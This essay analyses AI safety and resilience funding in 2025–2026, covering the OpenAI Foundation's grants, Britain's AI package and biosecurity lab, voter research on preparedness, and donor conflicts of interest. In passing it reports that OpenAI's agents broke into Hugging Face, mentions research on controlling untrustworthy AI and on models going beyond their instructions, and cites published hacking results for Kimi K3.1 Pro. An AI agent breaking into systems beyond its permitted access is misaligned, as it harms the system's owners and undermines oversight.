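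Only part of the $130 million is for resilience in the sense of withstanding a catastrophe. The program has four areas: biology, cybersecurity, AI model safety, and AI's effect on young people. Model safety includes alignment research and independent testing of models, which are prevention. The work on young people is about learning and development, and has little to do with catastrophes. The biology area includes both prevention, such as keeping dangerous materials away from attackers, and resilience, such as air cleaning and protective equipment.

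Spending has sped up. The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025. In December 2026 the Chinese news site TMTPost relayed a report that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million. At that rate of approval, the $25 billion pledge would last about seventeen years, or longer if some of the $1 billion went to programs outside the pledge.

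### Britain and other funders

In October 2026, shortly before its Budget, the British government announced a package of more than £600 million for AI. Only part of it is safety spending, since HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presented the package as a way to spread AI's benefits, help British firms grow and protect the country. It includes £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million for the AI Security Institute (AISI) and £60 million for a fund that backs British AI companies, according to *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026). Another £130 million is for cyber defense, according to *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026).

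The biosecurity money includes £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, according to EconoTimes' *UK Sets £165 Million AI Biosecurity Plan Ahead of Budget* (2026), so adding the two figures would count the lab twice. Biosecurity and cyber defense, which are mainly resilience, therefore get £295 million. The £120 million for AISI, which tests powerful models before release, is mainly prevention.

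The AI Biosecurity Lab will start by looking for new biological threats and speeding up work on vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts its backing at up to £300 million, but £200 million of that is from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies are giving credits, access to models and technical help instead of cash, according to *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). A company usually values credits at the price it charges customers. If providing the computing costs the company 40% of that price, £100 million in credits costs it £40 million. The credits are worth the full £100 million to the lab only if it would otherwise have bought that much from the same company.

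OpenAI's own largest commitment has the same difficulty. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion in subsidized access to its cybersecurity models, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. The chip company Nvidia has likewise pledged $250 million in computing power for AI safety research in Britain.

Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has been one of the main private funders of prevention. In early 2025 it invited proposals for about $40 million of technical AI safety research. It also granted $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), Redwood was one of two groups that OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The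 Hewlett Foundation, a smaller funder, awarded $3.4 million for research on whether models' test scores reflect what they can do in a real biology laboratory (UVA School of Data Science, *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*).

The dollar figures for Britain in the table use the exchange rate of late October 2026.

| Funder and amount | Purpose | Mainly prevention or resilience? | Form |
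|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, more than $130 million | Biology, cybersecurity, model safety, young people | Both | Grants |
| OpenAI, $1 billion | Cyber defense of essential services | Resilience | Subsidized model access, training, support |
| UK government, £165 million ($221 million) | Biosecurity, including the new lab | Resilience | Public money |
| UK government, £130 million ($174 million) | AI cyber defense | Resilience | Public money |
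| UK government, £120 million ($161 million) | AISI | Prevention | Public money |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, up to £200 million ($268 million) | AI Biosecurity Lab | Resilience | Credits, model access, support |
| Nvidia, $250 million | AI safety research in Britain | Prevention | Computing power |
| Coefficient Giving, $36 million | Redwood Research | Prevention | Grant |
| Hewlett Foundation, $3.4 million | Whether test scores predict laboratory skill | Informs both | Grant |

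The rows shouldn't be added up, because they mix cash with credits and cover periods that differ or are unknown. The British announcement, for instance, didn't say over how many years the lab would spend its £100 million. The table also leaves out the largest part of prevention, which is the work AI companies do themselves. They seldom publish what it costs. OpenAI's eleven-day pause in September must have been expensive, but it would not appear in a list of grants. Much of the spending on resilience is missing too. A hospital that buys a generator, for example, pays for it from the health budget and doesn't call it AI safety.

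### Whether anyone cut prevention

None of these funders is known to have cut prevention to pay for resilience. Britain increased funding for both. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes the £120 million for AISI as additional money. AISI might have received more if there had been no biosecurity lab, but nothing in the announcements suggests that ministers were choosing between the two.

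The OpenAI Foundation had no large prevention program to cut. It had only about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Its resilience money came from OpenAI's growth, and part of it is going to prevention.

OpenAI is the most suspicious case. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a website critical of the company, alleges that OpenAI dissolved four safety teams in roughly two years, most recently its Preparedness team, which dealt with catastrophic risks. That team closed shortly before the Hugging Face incident in July, and in September the company announced its $1 billion pledge for cyber defenders. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reported the pledge in the context of the criticism that followed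 the incident.

The timing is only weak evidence of displacement. OpenAI closed the first two teams in 2024, before the Foundation made its pledge. Closing a team also doesn't prove that spending fell, since its staff and work can move elsewhere in the company. By November, OpenAI had also added new containment measures. Comparing its safety research budgets before and after the reorganization would settle the question, but outsiders don't have those figures.

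Displacement is also least likely while budgets are growing, so the past two years are a weak test of it. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic go public as planned. Stan points out that money for independent scrutiny of AI companies will then depend on what those companies are worth. If their shares fell sharply, funders would have less to spend on prevention and resilience combined, and would have to choose between them.

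Qualified staff may run short before money does. The Cabinet Office wants the Biosecurity Lab to attract leading technical talent, as AISI has. Few people understand both advanced AI and biology, and someone who designs vaccines for the lab can't also test models for dangerous biological knowledge at AISI. When its launch was announced, the lab had no named director or site, so it was too early to tell whether it would take staff from prevention.

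### Measures that pay off without an AI disaster

Some resilience measures, such as cleaning indoor air, need not compete with AI safety because their ordinary benefits would justify the cost. Dal Porto and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the performance of a do-it-yourself (DIY) box fan air filter*, tested an air cleaner made from a household fan and five furnace filters. It cost about $75 to build and produced 600 to 850 cubic feet of clean air per minute, depending on fan speed.

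A classroom 30 feet square with a 9-foot ceiling holds 8,100 cubic feet of air. At its lowest speed, one of these cleaners would supply that much clean air about 4.4 times an hour. If ordinary ventilation already supplied it 1.5 times an hour, the cleaner would raise the total to 5.9 and reduce the amount of virus lingering in the room to about a quarter. This matches the factor of 4 that Buterin assumed for cleaner air. In a class of 25, the equipment would cost $3 per pupil, plus electricity and new filters.

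That estimate overstates the cleaner's benefit, because people also infect each other at close range, before a filter can help, and teachers may turn off a noisy fan. But the cleaner would reduce colds, flu and wildfire smoke every year, so a school could reasonably buy one regardless of its views on AI.

Protection against floods and storms pays off even without an AI catastrophe. The National Institute of Building Sciences (2019), in *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves*, estimated that federal grants for such work save an average of $6 per dollar spent. Backup power and trained repair crews would help after either a flood or a cyberattack, but moving a substation above flood level wouldn't stop a hacker.

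Stockpiled respirators are a harder case. Suppose a reusable one costs $30 and lasts ten years in storage. Equipping 10 million health and utility workers would cost $300 million, or $3 per worker a year. The respirators would be valuable in any severe pandemic, natural or engineered, but would otherwise go unused. A drill for shutting down whole cloud regions, or a laboratory that tests AI models, has even less value if the AI danger never materializes.

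This suggests that health and infrastructure budgets should pay for measures that are worthwhile regardless of AI risk, leaving AI safety funders to pay for alignment research, model testing and shutdown drills. This division works only if health and infrastructure officials spend the money, and they often don't.

### Why voters and companies matter

The best-known explanation for low spending on preparedness is that voters don't reward it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared county-level returns from American presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with disaster damage and federal spending. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of about $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

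Healy and Malhotra also estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage. If so, a president who moved $10 million from relief to preparedness would prevent about $150 million in damage but might lose votes. The $15 estimate is less certain than the voting result, because counties that receive preparedness money may differ from others in ways that also affect their later losses. The Institute of Building Sciences' figure of $6 is lower but would still make preparedness a bargain.

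Later work gives reason to doubt that voters are this shortsighted. John Gasper and Andrew Reeves (2011), in *Make It Rain?*, found that voters punish presidents and governors somewhat for bad weather, but respond much more to what officials do about it. When a president refuses a governor's request for disaster aid, voters tend to punish the president and reward the governor. Voters therefore pay attention to decisions about relief, but this doesn't contradict the finding on preparedness.

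Sean Gailmard and John Patty (2019) offer a different explanation in *Preventing Prevention*. In their model, voters are rational but can't tell whether a politician is spending on prevention because the danger is real or for private reasons. After a flood, everyone can see that people need help. Before one, a levee contract might be wise or might be a favor to the contractor. Voters can therefore reasonably withhold credit for prevention, even though this leaves the country with too little protection.

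This distrust would be a bigger problem for AI, where no past disasters show how much protection is enough. Carpenter (2026) proposes a partial remedy in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, which is for the US government to make insurers estimate their losses from hypothetical severe AI events, as it already does for terrorist attacks. Such estimates would be rough, but civil defense officials had nothing comparable to show Congress in 1951.

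None of this favors prevention over resilience, since voters who give no credit for a levee may also give none for a licensing law that stops an AI disaster they never hear about. Prevention and resilience differ more in who bears the cost. A licensing rule might cost five AI companies $100 million each, giving each good reason to hire lobbyists against it. If a resilience requirement spread the same $500 million across 10,000 hospitals and water utilities, each would pay $50,000. Few would bother to campaign for or against the requirement, but thousands of managers would have to carry it out. Kapoor and Narayanan's worry about weak government applies mainly to carrying it out.

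AI companies can also profit from some kinds of resilience. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a program that gives vetted developers and US government partners access to one of its biology models. The Daybreak pledge subsidizes the use of OpenAI's cybersecurity models. Both may do a lot of good, but they also build a market for OpenAI's products, which a hospital's paper records or a warehouse of respirators would not do. If resilience is left to AI companies to fund, it is therefore likely to favor defenses that run on AI, which would be the wrong ones to depend on during an AI shutdown.

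### A foundation that owns part of an AI company

The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct conflict of interest. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, which made the Foundation the largest charity in the United States. If a new restriction on AI lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.7 billion, roughly thirteen times its first $130 million in resilience grants. Whatever its staff believe, the Foundation has a financial reason to favor ways of reducing risk that let OpenAI keep growing.

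The *OpenAI Report Card* calls the arrangement a "structural conflict of interest", because nearly the same people govern the charity and the company. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Zico Kolter. Christiano joined in September 2026, about six weeks before a deadline OpenAI had agreed with California's attorney general. The critics regard this as the bare minimum.

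Their complaint is about OpenAI's governance in general, but there is a more specific objection to its use of the word "resilience". *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* notes that technology companies have used the term both to promote their philanthropy and to argue against regulation. Used this way, the term can make the technology seem inevitable and leave everyone else to adjust to it.

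Explaining the Foundation's reasoning, Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early staff thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment. He says alignment is still critical, but that as AI spreads, society will also need independent research, public infrastructure and new kinds of expertise. He compares AI to fire and electricity, which became safe through hydrants, fire departments, insulated wires and circuit breakers, and writes that "no general purpose technology ever made itself safe". These safeguards took millennia to develop for fire and decades for electricity, so he wants work on safeguards for AI to start now.

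The history is sound, but it supports restrictions at least as well as resilience. Zaremba's examples include building codes and the National Electrical Code, which restrict what builders and electricians may do. He also cites Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products. Insurers supported the laboratory in its early years because they had to pay for fire damage. The closest equivalent for AI would be a testing body whose funders lose money when AI causes harm. The OpenAI Foundation fits that description poorly because it would lose money not only from a disaster that ruined OpenAI, but also from a precaution that slowed the company down.

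The Foundation's four areas include model safety and independent evaluation, which could embarrass OpenAI. As Zaremba describes them, they don't include bans, licensing or limits on training. A foundation is entitled to leave those to others, but few others have comparable money, so the Foundation's choices could shape what the whole field works on. Hewlett's $3.4 million, for example, is less than a thirtieth of the first round of resilience grants.

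OpenAI's grants raise the same concern. In *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company announced support for 14 projects on economic opportunity and societal resilience, and said it wanted outsiders to test and challenge its ideas. The recipients include the American Enterprise Institute, the Progressive Policy Institute and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (Chalfant, 2026, *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*). Organizations like these also advise legislators on how to regulate AI. Newsrooms face a similar problem. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, Tofel (2026) counts $25 million in cash from OpenAI to American newsrooms. Tofel, who used to run the business side of ProPublica, doesn't think nonprofits should refuse corporate money, but urges caution about a donor of this size.

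A grant from an interested donor can still pay for good work. Letting people with no stake in OpenAI choose the recipients would protect independence better than turning down $130 million for pandemic defenses and model testing. The Foundation could also sell shares and hold other assets once OpenAI is publicly traded. The most convincing evidence of independence would be a large grant to a group that campaigns for limits OpenAI opposes.

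### Britain in the autumn of 2026

In September 2026 the British government faced calls to stop or slow AI development. Alex Sobel introduced the bill to ban superintelligence, and European technology leaders joined calls for a slowdown. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, wrote in a widely read post that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*, Ahmed (2026) asked Kanishka Narayan, the minister for artificial intelligence, about Coxon's claim.

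The minister said he took such warnings seriously and replied, "You have to harden and build your defenses." He called testing "good but clearly insufficient", so hardening would add to the testing Britain was already doing. He also hoped to lead work on international principles when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. But he did not propose a ban or a slowdown, which many of the people raising the alarm wanted.

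His view of the danger explains the choice. He was most concerned about cyberattacks, followed by biological and chemical risks and models that go beyond their instructions. He thought getting from these to a threat to human existence took "quite significant and severe" leaps of logic. Someone who believes almost all the likely harm is recoverable has good reason to put resilience first, as the earlier arithmetic showed. The government later said it would not support Sobel's bill, but a minister with these views would probably have opposed a ban even if Britain had had no resilience plans.

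The government's plans in October also combined resilience with mild forms of prevention. On October 12 the minister gave a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), and the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced protective measures. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reported that the measures included new incident response arrangements and "tweaks to legislation". The spending package followed twelve days later and allocated about two and a half times as much to biosecurity and cyber defense as to AISI.

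So Britain offered hardening, along with testing and modest legal changes, instead of a ban. This only partly matches what critics of resilience fear. Resilience didn't take money from prevention, and there is no evidence that it changed any minister's mind about superintelligence. But it gave the government something substantial to announce while turning down the bill, which may have made the bill easier to refuse.

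In its statement before the Budget, the government argued that the economic benefits of AI "will only be realised" if infrastructure, public services and businesses are resilient. This should worry those critics more, because it makes resilience partly a way to let AI spread further, which is the effect they fear.

Unlike a British ban, hardening could work against models built elsewhere, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose hacking results AISI published in December. Spending on hardening doesn't weaken the case for an international limit on more dangerous systems, but Britain will have trouble getting one through the G20. According to Ahmed, the White House had reportedly told members to avoid new global rules.
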